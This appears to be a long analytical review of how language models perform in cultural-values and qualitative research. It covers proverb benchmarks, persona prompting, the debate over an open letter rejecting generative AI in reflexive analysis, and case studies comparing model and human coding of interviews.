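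*WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) contains 39,838 proverbs from 30 languages and regional varieties, with explanations that native speakers wrote or checked. Native speakers also rated models' explanations, with ratings converted to a 0-to-1 scale. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79, GPT-5.4 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.55, while three small open models scored 0.31 or less. Models' explanations of Italian and English proverbs got the highest ratings, and those of Hindi and Kashmiri proverbs the lowest. Ratings were also lower for proverbs in Arabic dialects than for those in standard and classical Arabic.

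Models had more trouble matching a proverb to one with the same lesson in another language. No model produced the annotators' exact choice more than 1.4% of the time, though this standard is strict because several proverbs may be good equivalents. Still, the results suggest that misunderstanding, as well as averaging, can cause poor cultural coverage. A model that misreads a Kashmiri saying cannot report the lesson, however varied its answers are.

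A model can also agree well with people on average but differ from them on disputed values. Lejarraga, Wulff and Hertwig (2026), in *Proverbs As A Window On Collective Prescriptions*, had Gemma 3 27B rate nearly 50,000 proverbs in English on nine dimensions, such as risk against caution. Two research assistants rated 500 of them. Gemma's ratings of individual proverbs correlated more strongly with the assistants' average than the assistants' ratings did with each other, partly because an average of two people's ratings is less erratic than either person's.

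Gemma and the assistants all rated proverbs as favouring caution, long-term thinking, honesty and kindness. Their ratings differed most on dimensions where proverbs contradict one another. The assistants' ratings leaned towards hierarchy and self-interest, whereas Gemma's were neutral or slightly favoured other people's interests. Gemma's ratings also leaned towards autonomy, but the assistants' did not. Two assistants aren't enough to establish what proverbs teach, but a researcher who relied on Gemma's high overall agreement with them would have missed these differences over contested values.

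### Whether a local language or a persona restores variety

Researchers often try to make a model's answers as varied as people's by telling it whom to imitate or by writing the prompt in the community's language. In Wu and Piper's main experiment, every prompt already gave the model the persona of a native speaker from the relevant country. When they also translated the instructions into that person's language, Gemini's morals varied more across languages and GPT-4o's varied less, but both still varied much less than people's. The new morals were also less similar to human ones, because they were longer and more closely tied to the plot.

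Gemini's average gain did not hold for every story. For a Brazilian novel about a man looking back on his life, the English instructions produced morals about lost wealth, honour, regret and living in the present. With local instructions, nearly all 14 morals were about failing to face the truth about oneself.

Eriksson and colleagues also questioned the models in local languages, for 16 societies and 30 of their scenarios. This recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing variation, depending on the model. To see whether the extra variation was accurate, they asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Using a society's own language brought the added differences closer to the real ones in two models but not in the other two. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the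 difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

The direction of the effect can also depend on the model. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in a user's native language with English prompts that named the same country. Prompting in the native language moved Claude's answers further towards collectivist values, which put the group before the individual, but moved Gemini's towards individualist ones. A researcher studying how collectivist a community is could get opposite impressions from the two models.

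Giving a model a native speaker's persona is also no substitute for having it answer in that speaker's language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about personal relationships. In one condition, the model answered in English as a "native speaker" of one of 12 other languages. In the other, it answered in that language and the researchers translated the reply. The persona's advice used more words of warmth and belonging, but it was less concrete and, by GPT-4o's ratings, less attentive to the other person's feelings. It also recommended confrontation more often. Won and Hu did not ask real speakers for advice, so we can't tell from their study which version is closer to what a Korean or Turkish friend would say.

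*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which naming a country moved models' survey answers only part of the way towards that country's values. Age and gender seem to help even less. When Russo and colleagues gave models personas based on commenters' ages and genders, the models matched the split in human verdicts slightly less closely than the best models did without personas.

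They had more success with values taken from people's own reasons. For each topic, they measured how often commenters mentioned each value, drew a random set of values in those proportions, and told the model to reason from that set. Repeating this with new sets improved the match with people by 64.3% and increased the diversity of values by 13.1%. The method first needs a large collection of the community's reasons, so a researcher would still have to ask people what they think.

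## Testimony: what qualitative researchers report and why they disagree

In *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*, Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty qualitative researchers between June and August 2024 about their experience with language models. The researchers came from seven fields, including sociology, political science and human-computer interaction. Sixteen were doctoral students, and all but one worked at North American universities.

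In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, fourteen participants said they were actively exploring models for collecting or analysing data. We can't infer how common such use is, because the team recruited partly through their own networks. They also cite early research in which 81% of researchers used language models somewhere in their work, but that figure isn't specific to qualitative research.

### What they used models for

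Most of the twenty researchers talked about ChatGPT. Seven had used a model to write or edit recruitment or interview materials. One, who was neither American nor a native English speaker, used it to make recruitment emails sound more American. Another had a model translate consent forms and then asked a native speaker to check the translations.

Analysis usually went less well. One researcher asked ChatGPT for general themes, found the results poor and coded the material by hand. Another called its codes "uninteresting". A narrower request worked better for a researcher who had interviewed people about grief. The interviews already fell into clear categories, but these were hard to name. Without giving ChatGPT the interviews, the researcher asked it for themes from existing theories of grief and used the list as a starting point for the codebook.

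The most elaborate project dealt with gender-based harassment on Reddit. The researcher developed 16 or 18 categories from an initial set of comments, had a model label millions more to find the rare relevant ones, and then analysed those by hand. The model made this analysis possible, because nobody could have read all the comments.

The complaints about vague codes are weak evidence about current models. They concern 2024 systems, which people mostly used through a chat window, without the careful prompts of the better agreement studies. Other objections were less about how well the models worked.

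### What they would not hand over

Researchers who studied undocumented immigrants, political exiles and people with disabilities said that nobody should put those participants' data into the models then readily available, because exposure could have grave consequences. Another researcher removed identifying words, such as product names, from quotations before pasting them into ChatGPT. Several people objected to using ChatGPT because it sends data to a company, but didn't mention that running a model on their own computer would avoid this.

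Some researchers thought using a model would damage their relationship with participants. One feared that people they hoped to keep working with would lose trust if they learned that a model had processed their words. Others worried about who would interpret the data. A doctoral student in anthropology asked how she could know she hadn't missed something interesting if a model had worked out the themes for her. Several said they learned from hesitations and body movements, which a transcript leaves out. One researcher had seen AI mislabel queer content as hateful, the kind of error that would misrepresent a community's values.

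These researchers disagreed about how much of the work models should do. A former sociology professor thought models would be excellent at bringing up topics, provided people decided what the themes were. A communication student said that doing the work by hand was part of the reason for doing qualitative research at all.

### Models that arrived with the software

Some researchers used AI without choosing to. Atlas.ti, a program for organizing and coding qualitative data, showed one of them a thematic analysis that they didn't like. Another said they saw such features "not by choice". A team using MAXQDA, a similar program, did not use its new AI features because the team could not confirm that its data agreement allowed them. Four people wondered whether using the writing assistant Grammarly counted as using AI. Surveys may therefore undercount AI use, because researchers can't report using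 a model they don't know is there.

In *What I think about what's happening in the Qual-AI space*, Silver, who directs the CAQDAS (computer-assisted qualitative data analysis software) Networking Project and teaches researchers to use this software, describes the same change. Silver writes that developers used to start with a problem that researchers had, but after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 they had a new capability and went looking for uses. When Silver asks researchers why they are considering these tools, they often say they want to save time, do better analysis or avoid being left behind.

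Some researchers have also told Silver that they will not ask interviewees for permission to use AI, because they expect them to refuse, which would stop the project. Silver finds this very worrying. It also suggests that AI use may be more common than researchers publicly admit, especially since some students Schroeder and colleagues interviewed feared that their universities would penalize them for using ChatGPT.

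### The open letter

In December 2025, the journal *Qualitative Inquiry* published *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an open letter by five researchers on behalf of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. Two of the five, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, developed reflexive thematic analysis. The five gave three reasons, according to Bond University's *Scholars reject AI in qualitative research* (2025): generative AI is a simulated intelligence that cannot make meaning, qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice, and the technology harms the environment and workers in the Global South.

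The first two grounds support an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. In reflexive analysis, the researcher examines how her own position shapes her reading, and this examination is part of the analysis.
2. A model has no position of its own to examine.
3. So a model cannot carry out a reflexive analysis.
4. So researchers should not use a model in any phase of one, including initial coding.

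*Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* (Cotter, De and Kumar, 2026) makes the best case for step 2. It responds to a study in which Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries. When Cotter and colleagues interview students, they consider how being professors affects what the students say and how they interpret it, and they explain this to their readers. A model has no body, life history or relationship with the students to consider, but it can still reproduce the stereotypes and dominant views in its training data, so it isn't neutral.

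A model can write a paragraph about its likely biases, and the paragraph may be accurate, but it would describe patterns in training data rather than a life that shaped how the model interprets a particular student's words. If reflexivity means examining how one's own life shapes one's interpretations, only someone who has lived a life can do it, and step 3 follows.

Step 4 is harder to defend, because reflexive researchers use tape recorders, which can't reflect on their position either. The argument also needs the premise that the model's task is interpretive. This is plausible for initial coding, because deciding what to label affects everything that comes later. It is much less plausible for correcting a transcript's punctuation. Searching interviews for passages "about respect" falls in between, since the model has to decide which passages count.

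Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, quotes Jowsey and colleagues' acknowledgement that the third ground in their letter is more ethical than methodological, although they see all three grounds as connected. If the harm to workers who filter toxic content is a reason to avoid models, it is equally a reason to avoid them in deductive coding or when writing emails. Better working conditions and lower energy use might answer this objection, but a more accurate model would not.

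The signatures show that many experienced researchers consider the technology incompatible with reflexive work, but not what share of the field agrees, because nobody counted the people who saw the letter and declined to sign. Braun and Clarke also have special authority on what their own method requires. Anyone with the transcripts can check whether a model invents quotations, which neither Braun and Clarke's authority nor 417 more signatures can establish.

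### Opacity and the cost of checking

Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on a claim about who can make meaning. They argue that coding with generative AI is not methodologically valid because it fails standards that interpretive researchers already accept. Those standards require that readers can trace findings to the data and that researchers can account for how they reached them. Companies keep changing their models and don't disclose how they trained them, and most studies don't report details such as the prompt and the model's settings.

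Couto Teixeira and colleagues think that checking the model's output, the usual remedy, cancels much of the benefit of using a model. A researcher can quickly check a code the model applied by reading the passage, but to find one it missed, she has to read everything else. In the invented interview with the cleaner, she could easily reject "ambition", but she would notice that "not being talked down to" was missing only by reading the mother's words herself.

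This is a good argument against using a model to save time on twenty interviews that the researcher ought to know well anyway. It is weaker for millions of Reddit comments, where the alternative is to leave most of them unread, and where checking a random sample can show roughly how many relevant comments the model missed. The complaint about documentation is a reason to improve reporting, not to reject the technology. Couto Teixeira and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that generative AI cannot meet the standards "in its current opaque form".

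Better documentation would not satisfy other critics. Nguyen and Welch (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis*, call the interpretation of meaning "an inherently human capability". *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025) objects to placing any model between researchers and the people they study, arguing that this distorts the conditions under which researchers can gain meaningful knowledge.

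### De Paoli's second test

Several researchers have replied to the letter. Stefano De Paoli argues against a categorical rejection in *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a longer paper, *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), De Paoli complains that critics rely on philosophical assumptions or badly designed experiments.

De Paoli mainly criticizes an earlier paper led by Jowsey, which tested Microsoft's Copilot on five published datasets. He repeated the test with a different model and a different procedure on one of those datasets, from a study of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and the practitioners who support them.

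| | Test led by Jowsey | De Paoli's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Copilot, September 2024 | GPT-4o, December 2025 |
| Procedure | All the interviews and all phases of analysis in one prompt | One interview at a time for coding, with separate steps for merging codes and forming themes |
| Themes | 8, all about parents | 8 about parents and 6 about practitioners |
| Quotations | 7 of 8 invented, 1 altered | 21 of 21 sampled came from the transcripts, 4 of them shortened |

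The comparison shows that Copilot's failure on this dataset was not a failure of language models in general. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the procedure and how much from the model. The sample of quotations is also small. If GPT-4o had invented 13% of its 273 quotations, a random sample of 21 would still have contained no invented ones about 5% of the time:

0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05

So the result rules out anything like Copilot's error rate, but not a rate that would trouble a careful researcher.

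The quality of GPT-4o's themes is harder to judge, because De Paoli matched them to the original ones himself, mostly by their labels. One original theme included a subtheme about parents who coped by keeping up a façade. De Paoli matched that theme partly to GPT-4o's "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies", which covers the topic but not what the parents were doing. He thinks the system's analysis may be good enough to justify further tests, but he doesn't think it was better than the original researchers' analysis.

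In 1950, Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether people could tell a machine's answers from a human's. De Paoli borrows this approach and proposes asking whether a person and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. He points out that nobody can directly observe understanding in another person either, so it is odd to demand it of a machine.

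This makes the dispute easier to test, but it also changes what the dispute is about. Someone who practises reflexive analysis could accept every number in the table and still object, because she values the researcher's engagement with the material as well as the resulting themes. De Paoli's best answer is that the researcher remains part of the system. He describes his own choices, such as keeping the model's randomness low, as reflexivity. But that reflexivity comes from De Paoli and not from the model, which is close to the letter's position.

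His reply to the worry about opacity is less convincing. He argues that people could trust models without understanding them, as they do aeroplanes. But a plausible misreading of an interview, unlike a plane crash, may never be noticed.

### Leaving the researcher in charge

A model might help a researcher to be reflexive, even if only a person can be. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, describes a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions. A model agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time, but Goh is more interested in a disagreement over a child's personal anecdote, which the model counted as evidence for an argument and the analysts had dismissed. The analysts decided they had been wrong and reconsidered what they meant by reasoning.

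Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, so he has an interest in the outcome, as two readers pointed out in the comments. One of them also objected that agreement is the wrong standard for reflexive work. Glessmer (2026), in a post about the method, quotes the view behind this objection, that coding can never be "accurate". The anecdote still matters on that view, even though the 96% doesn't, because it shows analysts questioning their own assumptions. A colleague could have prompted the same rethinking, so the example is most useful to researchers who work alone. They may still have to press a model for criticism, and one researcher whom Schroeder and colleagues interviewed begged ChatGPT for it and never got any.

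In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, a March 2026 reply to the letter, Greenhalgh shares its concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but denies that they justify rejecting every use of AI. Greenhalgh proposes arguing instead about epistemic authority, meaning who decides what the data show. This approach distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by a person who uses AI. If a model labels the mother's wish for her son "ambition", a researcher gives up that authority by copying the label into her results, but keeps it if she returns to the transcript and decides on "dignity".

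The distinction is sound, but a researcher may cross it without noticing. Once she has seen the model's suggestion of "ambition", she may find it harder to think of anything else. Schroeder and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which researchers wanted to avoid AI suggestions early in their analysis for this reason. Making the final decision is therefore not enough to keep authority over the interpretation, and a cautious researcher would code the material herself before looking at the model's version.

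Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, compare generative AI with the analysis software that qualitative researchers already use. They think generative AI can legitimately support reflexive work under the researcher's close control, and that rejecting it outright could isolate the field and stop its methods from developing. History gives them some support, since critics of the early software also feared that it would distance researchers from their data. But that fear has a better basis with generative AI, because a model proposes the codes, while most of the early software stored and retrieved codes that people had written.

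Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026) make the most specific proposal, in *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*. They object to treating generative AI as one thing. Many models are open, meaning researchers can run them on their own computers and configure them, and some developers have also published their training data. This openness answers much of the complaint about commercial secrecy and some of the concerns about privacy. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about opacity, because even with all of a model's training data, researchers can't easily explain why it assigned one code rather than another.

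Ibrahim and colleagues also think that these models suit qualitative work because they represent a word according to its context. They suggest fairly modest uses, such as asking for a rival reading of a passage or for cases that don't fit the researcher's theme. The researcher would practise what they call technological reflexivity, examining how the tool affects her analysis as she already examines how her own background does. This involves recording prompts, looking for the model's biases, and analysing some of the material independently to compare with the model's results.

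Under this proposal, the researcher still has to do the reflecting, but she has more to reflect on. Wheeler's *Technological reflexivity in practice* applies the idea by comparing how MAXQDA, NVivo and ChatGPT affect the analysis of an emotionally charged survey. The approach requires researchers to know that a model is involved, and they don't always know this when software companies add one to a familiar program.

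The five people who wrote the letter appear to have published no detailed answer to these replies. De Paoli cites a LinkedIn post in which one of them, Deborah Lupton, responded to comments on the letter by asking whether AI worship was "the new Religion". "Worship" may describe the attitude of some users, but not that of researchers who propose to check a model's work against their own.

### Which claims evidence could settle

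The two sides are often arguing about different questions. Some of their claims are predictions about what happens when researchers use models, and others are about what interpretation is or who should do it.

| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Models invent quotations. | Checking the quotations against the transcripts |
| Checking a model's work takes as long as doing it by hand. | Timing both, including the search for omissions |
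| Seeing a model's codes first narrows what a researcher notices. | Randomly assigning researchers to code before or after seeing them |
| Participants will lose trust in researchers who use models. | Asking participants |
| The technology's harms outweigh its benefits. | Evidence about the harms, plus a judgment about how much they matter |
| A model cannot make meaning. | Mostly an agreement about what "making meaning" requires |
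| Reflexive analysis requires a person. | A decision about what the method is for |
| People should do research about people. | No experiment, because this is a claim about value |

*Generative-AI, Critical Thinking and Reflexivity in Interpretive Qualitative Analysis* describes a project on whether the AI tools built into analysis software can contribute to researchers' reflexivity. A positive result would support the replies to step 4 of the letter's argument but would not affect step 2, because a tool can help someone reflect without itself reflecting.

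More testimony would help with only some of these claims. Researchers know best what they value in their work and what they are unwilling to delegate. They are less reliable judges of how a model affects their reading, because they can't easily notice an idea the model kept them from having. *Voices of Researchers* (2025) collected answers from 214 published qualitative researchers, about ten times as many as Schroeder and colleagues interviewed, but it too studied perceptions.

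When researchers talk about trust, they are guessing how other people would react. One researcher interviewed by Schroeder and colleagues feared that participants would feel betrayed, and some whom Silver met were so sure they would be refused that they decided not to ask. Researchers could find out by explaining in the consent form what a model would do with the interview and letting people agree to the interview but refuse the use of the model.

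## Cases of use: when a model's reading stands in for a community's

Researchers need to decide what a model will do with an interview before a consent form can explain it. Suppose a mother says in an interview that she wants her son to "live with dignity". A model might help an analyst read the interview by marking the passages about respect. It might produce a summary that replaces her words, so that an education authority learns that 31% of mothers value dignity and never opens a transcript. Or someone could have the model answer in her place, by telling it to imagine being a mother who cleans houses and asking what she hopes for.

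| What the model does | What the reader gets | How someone could find a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Helps an analyst read | Her words and a suggested code | Reread the passage |
| Replaces her words | A category or a percentage | Go back to the transcripts, if anyone kept them |
| Answers in her place | An answer she never gave | Ask her, or mothers like her |

A model's readings that were meant to help analysts can end up replacing people's own words, without any change to the software, because nobody reads the transcripts any more.

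### Ambiguity collapse

In 2023, a school district in Iowa had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". It asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that the Bible is a borderline case under such a law. A yes or no from the model hides the fact that people could reasonably argue either way.

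This is ambiguity collapse, in which the model's choice of one meaning replaces the discussion and dispute that would normally settle it. The term may have several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to bodies, feelings or reputations, or one meaning with an unclear boundary, like "tall". Ambiguity collapse doesn't include cases where context makes one sense clearly right, so a model that took "boy" in the mother's interview to mean a child would just be wrong.

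People and institutions also decide what things mean, and a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ from them because huge numbers of people ask the same system, tend to treat its polished answer as final, and can't appeal it as they could a court's ruling. Of the nine risks in the taxonomy, four are most relevant to interpreting interviews.

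| Risk | What it would mean for "dignity" | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative closure | The team stops arguing about whether the office job belongs under "dignity" or "ambition". | An argument from how coding normally works |
| Displaced interpretive authority | The model's developers decide what counts as dignity, instead of the researchers or the parents. | Real cases of people consulting models, but the harm is argued |
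| Normative smuggling | The model applies its own standard of dignity, and the result looks like a neutral label. | Experiments on models' standards; the concealment is argued |
| Interpretive lock-in | Later researchers reuse the labels as facts, and the first reading becomes the standard one. | Mostly analogy, with some reuse of model labels in research |

In discussing deliberative closure, Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how teams doing thematic analysis put awkward passages under a temporary "miscellaneous" heading and return to them later. Those passages often show that the categories need changing. A model that gives every passage a code leaves the team no miscellaneous passages to revisit. This is a good reason to expect less deliberation, but it isn't a measurement of how much teams deliberate with and without a model.

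Normative smuggling has better support. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite experiments in which different models used different implicit definitions of hate speech, and others in which models made their own trade-offs between values on everyday tasks instead of matching people's preferences. They explain the concealment with philosopher Rowan Bell's account of thick concepts that pass as pure description. "Obesity", for example, sounds like a measurement but carries judgments about discipline and worth. Schmer-Galunder recalls an older case, the image collection ImageNet, which sorted pictures of people into 2,833 subcategories. Kate Crawford found a smiling woman in a bikini under "slattern". Anyone who used the collection as a neutral list also adopted that judgment.

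Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which several models judged scenarios by the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its own models. The models disagreed about what would benefit humanity in 85% of scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take this as a sign that reasonable people could differ too, but they add that agreement might have been even more troubling, because it would have suggested a consensus that doesn't exist. If agreement and disagreement between models are both signs of ambiguity collapse, neither can test for it. A test would have to show first that informed members of a community still differ over a case after discussing it, and then that people who see only the model's answer become less aware of that difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their contribution conceptual and hope that others will measure the harms.

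A community may also need to leave a word's meaning open. The slogan "we are the 99%" brought together people who were angry about debt, housing and wages, partly because they could use it without agreeing on which mattered most. Parents who demand "dignity" from a school might likewise mean different things by it. A report that grouped them by what they meant could be accurate and still make it harder for them to act together.

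### Five conversations about life after a stroke

*Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (Beck, Cucinella and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually open account of a model helping analysts. At a 2024 conference workshop in Madrid, five people who had had strokes designed aids for daily life with clinicians, researchers and engineers. Each joined a different group and had a different goal: to ride a bicycle again, shower independently, cook with a weakened arm, get pills out of a blister pack, or clip their fingernails.

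Software transcribed about an hour and a half of recorded talk from each group and translated it from Spanish into English. GPT-5.5, running in Microsoft's Copilot, then had to name each group's solution, the ten most important considerations behind it, and up to five considerations the patient had raised. It had to express each consideration in at most five words and support it with an exact quotation.

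Before looking at the model's output, two researchers did the same task by hand, one for the cycling group and one for the cooking group. Beck and colleagues found that the lists overlapped on many points but differed in emphasis. They judged the agreement adequate and relied on the model for the other three groups. They also printed the lists side by side. These are the considerations credited to the man who wanted to cycle, with related entries placed in the same row:

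| Researcher | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Being scared of falling | Balance fear |
| Do it real | Outdoor cycling preference |
| Having the right conditions | Traffic safety concern |
| Confidence in your body | – |
| Good spirit and new perspectives | – |
| – | Arm and leg limitation |
| – | Coordination difficulty |

Only the first two rows are based on the same quotations, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 2/8, or 0.25. Counting the third row as a match raises it to 3/7, or about 0.43.

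The entries that only the researcher listed reveal more about the man than those that only GPT-5.5 listed. The researcher noted that he thought about selling his motorcycles and bicycles for two days after the stroke and stopped on the third. The researcher also credited him with saying "you don't have the same confidence in your body". GPT-5.5 quoted a remark about lack of confidence in its list for the whole group, but put it under "Proprioception loss", the loss of the sense of where one's limbs are. The groups' worksheets, which four researchers separately analysed, showed that the man himself had named confidence as a central challenge.

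The cooking group shows a similar difference. The researcher wrote "Given up on hand", quoting the woman's words "I've given it up because it's impossible". The closest entry in GPT-5.5's list is "Grip is difficult". Both are accurate, but the model's entry describes only an impairment, while the researcher's also records that she has given up on the hand, which makes it the thicker description in Geertz's terms.

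Two examples can't establish that models generally miss this kind of meaning. Both readers had to leave things out because they were limited to five entries, and some of the model's entries for the woman, such as wanting the arm to bother her less, appear in the researcher's list for the whole group. Only one person read each transcript for the comparison, so we don't know how much two people would have differed.

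Beck and colleagues checked that every quotation from the model appeared in the transcripts. This check can catch invented quotations, but it doesn't show who was speaking. GPT-5.5 listed "Support left-side awareness" among the considerations raised by the man who wanted to shower independently. The supporting quotation includes the words "he has to think about that so much", so somebody else seems to be talking about him, unless the translation is at fault. The researcher who read the cooking transcript similarly credited the woman with a sentence that begins "She'd like to". Clinicians who treated the patients sat beside them in the workshop, so an analyst could easily mistake a clinician's account for a patient's.

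The stakes were low, and the researchers had the worksheets as a second source. But there were only five transcripts, and a Spanish-speaking researcher had already gone through them to remove names, so the amount of material doesn't explain why they needed a model.

### Interviews that a model both held and coded

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages over one week in December 2025. It asked everyone the same core questions and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Claude then sorted the answers into categories and picked out representative quotations. A small team at Anthropic analysed the results after identifying details had been removed.

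Most of the people who checked the readings were Anthropic's own researchers. In its description of the tool, Anthropic says that researchers work with it throughout the analysis to validate and interpret the findings. In an earlier Anthropic study of conversations with Claude, human raters agreed with the model's labels 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the label. These figures concern different labels and aren't corrected for chance.

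*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a trial with 1,250 professionals. When asked how well the conversation had captured their thoughts, about 97% of participants gave at least 5 out of 7. This is encouraging about the interviewing, but people who feel they expressed themselves well can still object to how someone later categorizes them. Anthropic also published the transcripts with the participants' consent, so other researchers can code them and compare the results.

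In the larger study, Claude could assign several concerns to each person but only one main hope. The largest group, 19%, wanted "professional excellence", and 11% wanted "time freedom". Many people talked first about productivity, then about their families when Claude asked what a better working life would make possible. One worker in Colombia had been able to "cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". Anthropic concludes that wanting to automate emails was "in actuality" a wish for more time with family.

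That is a plausible reading, and a questionnaire without follow-up questions would probably have missed it. But asking people what a wish is ultimately for also encourages them to name something deeper than work. Someone may want to do a job well for its own sake and also want to be home for dinner. The model can assign only one code, so it has to rank one wish above the other. The gap between 19% and 11% therefore depends partly on the question and the coding rule.

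The category "financial independence" shows how a name can hide what people value. It was the main hope of 15% of people in East Asia, the highest share of any region, compared with 10% worldwide. A review of the quotations suggested that East Asian respondents often connected money with obligations to their families. One Korean user wanted it to pay for their parents' retirement, a value closer to "duty" in the codebook for the mother's interview. A reader who saw only the figure and the category's definition, which mentions passive income and escaping economic constraints, might take the result as a sign of individualism. Anthropic gives no count of cases like the Korean user's, but this one shows why someone needs to read the quotations behind a percentage before saying what a community values.

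The format of an interview also affects what there is to code. Anthropic's interviewer worked only in text. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared spoken and typed answers across 252 interviews conducted by an AI. Spoken answers contained more than three times as many words as typed ones and received 28% more thematic codes, although 55% of participants preferred typing. A community whose members talk more easily than they type could therefore appear, in typed interviews, to care about fewer things than it does.

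Cotter and colleagues think the interviewer's identity matters too. Someone who grew up poor may speak more freely about debt to an interviewer with a similar background, which a model can't have. Some people may prefer the model for the same reason, since several of Anthropic's respondents valued talking to an AI without feeling judged.

### Voices that would otherwise go unread

The best argument for such studies is that the alternative may be no study at all. In a comment under the article by Cotter and colleagues, a reader, Fadi Najadat, agreed that models can't fully replace human researchers, but asked how people could hold 80,000 interviews across so many countries and languages. Kommers and colleagues make the same argument more generally, describing human analysts as the bottleneck.

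People have done qualitative research on nearly this scale before. Anthropic mentions the USC Shoah Foundation's testimony archive and the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor" project, each with about 60,000 participants. Reading also takes less time than interviewing. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 6,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, to read all 80,508 once. A doctoral student could not do this, but a large company could if it had readers for all 70 languages.

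A study also doesn't need people to read every transcript. Reading a random sample of 1,000 would take about 83 hours and estimate the 19% figure to within about two and a half percentage points. The sample would include only about 25 people from Sub-Saharan Africa, because the region supplied roughly 2,000 of the participants. But the researchers know where participants live, so they could have someone read all 2,000 interviews from the region in about 170 hours.

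A model is hardest to replace when researchers can identify a group's members only by what they say, such as people who mention caring for a dying parent. The researcher who used a model to find rare comments about harassment on Reddit had to search this way. But a model that overlooks unfamiliar ways of speaking may miss some of the people it would be most useful for a large study to include.

Having a model read an interview is also not enough for the participant to be heard. An interview that adds one to the count for "professional excellence" barely changes a percentage. Anthropic's searchable wall of quotations gives some participants more than that, but Claude helped choose which ones. Everyone in the study already used Claude, so reading the interviews faster did nothing for people who don't.

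### Answering in a community's place

When a model answers on people's behalf, there is no transcript to check its answer against. The American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", because an insurance case depended on the word's ordinary meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the model answered yes, but that other prompts produced the opposite answer. Supporters of the practice think models can approximate how most people read a text, more cheaply and consistently than a judge with a dictionary. They may be right, but nobody has asked the English speakers whose understanding the model is meant to represent.

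In 2025, the University of North Carolina School of Law reported on a mock trial in which an AI jury found a teenager not guilty. Some chatbots answer religious questions in the role of a mufti or a rabbi, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that these chatbots reduce traditions with many opinions to a single one. They also fear that people who are used to being ignored will stop speaking if institutions come to trust models more. This last fear applies a philosophical idea and is not a finding about models.

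For research on values, the main danger is that differences within a group disappear. When someone asks a model to speak as a Rohingya father, it answers as a single father and has to supply everything the prompt leaves out. The experiments on story morals and everyday norms found that models' answers vary less than people's, even when the prompt names a country. Asking the model a hundred times would give a hundred answers, but the variation among them would come from the model rather than from differences among the fathers in the camp.

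Better simulation wouldn't solve the whole problem. Schmer-Galunder argues that AI systems treat a community as a collection of separate individuals, whereas many societies think of people as formed by their relationships. She mentions Aboriginal songlines, which still give people responsibility for particular areas of land according to their ties to it. Where the right to speak about something is assigned in a similar way, even a correct answer from a model would come from a source without that right. Researchers can reasonably use simulated answers to try out interview questions, but not as evidence of what the community thinks.

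### How well the safeguards protect a community's account

Attaching a quotation to every code is the easiest safeguard to add. Beck and colleagues' check shows that a model can supply real quotations, and in Anthropic's study the quotations showed the family obligations behind "financial independence". But a real quotation can still be interpreted in more than one way. The cyclist's words "It feels more natural to me. Seeing things" supported both "Do it real" and "Outdoor cycling preference". Quotations also don't show what the model left out, so someone still has to read some complete interviews.

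Presenting competing readings side by side addresses more of the problem. Readers can see where GPT-5.5 and the researchers differ only because Beck and colleagues printed both sets of lists instead of merging them or reporting a single score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that software could show several interpretations by default, with short reasons and a note on where they differ. They also describe a method Dave Wilner has presented for content moderation. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy.

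A research team could do the same with several wordings of its definition of "dignity". This would identify passages whose code changes with the wording, but not passages that the model misreads the same way every time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues present these designs as sketches, so their value for interview research is supported more by reasoning than by results.

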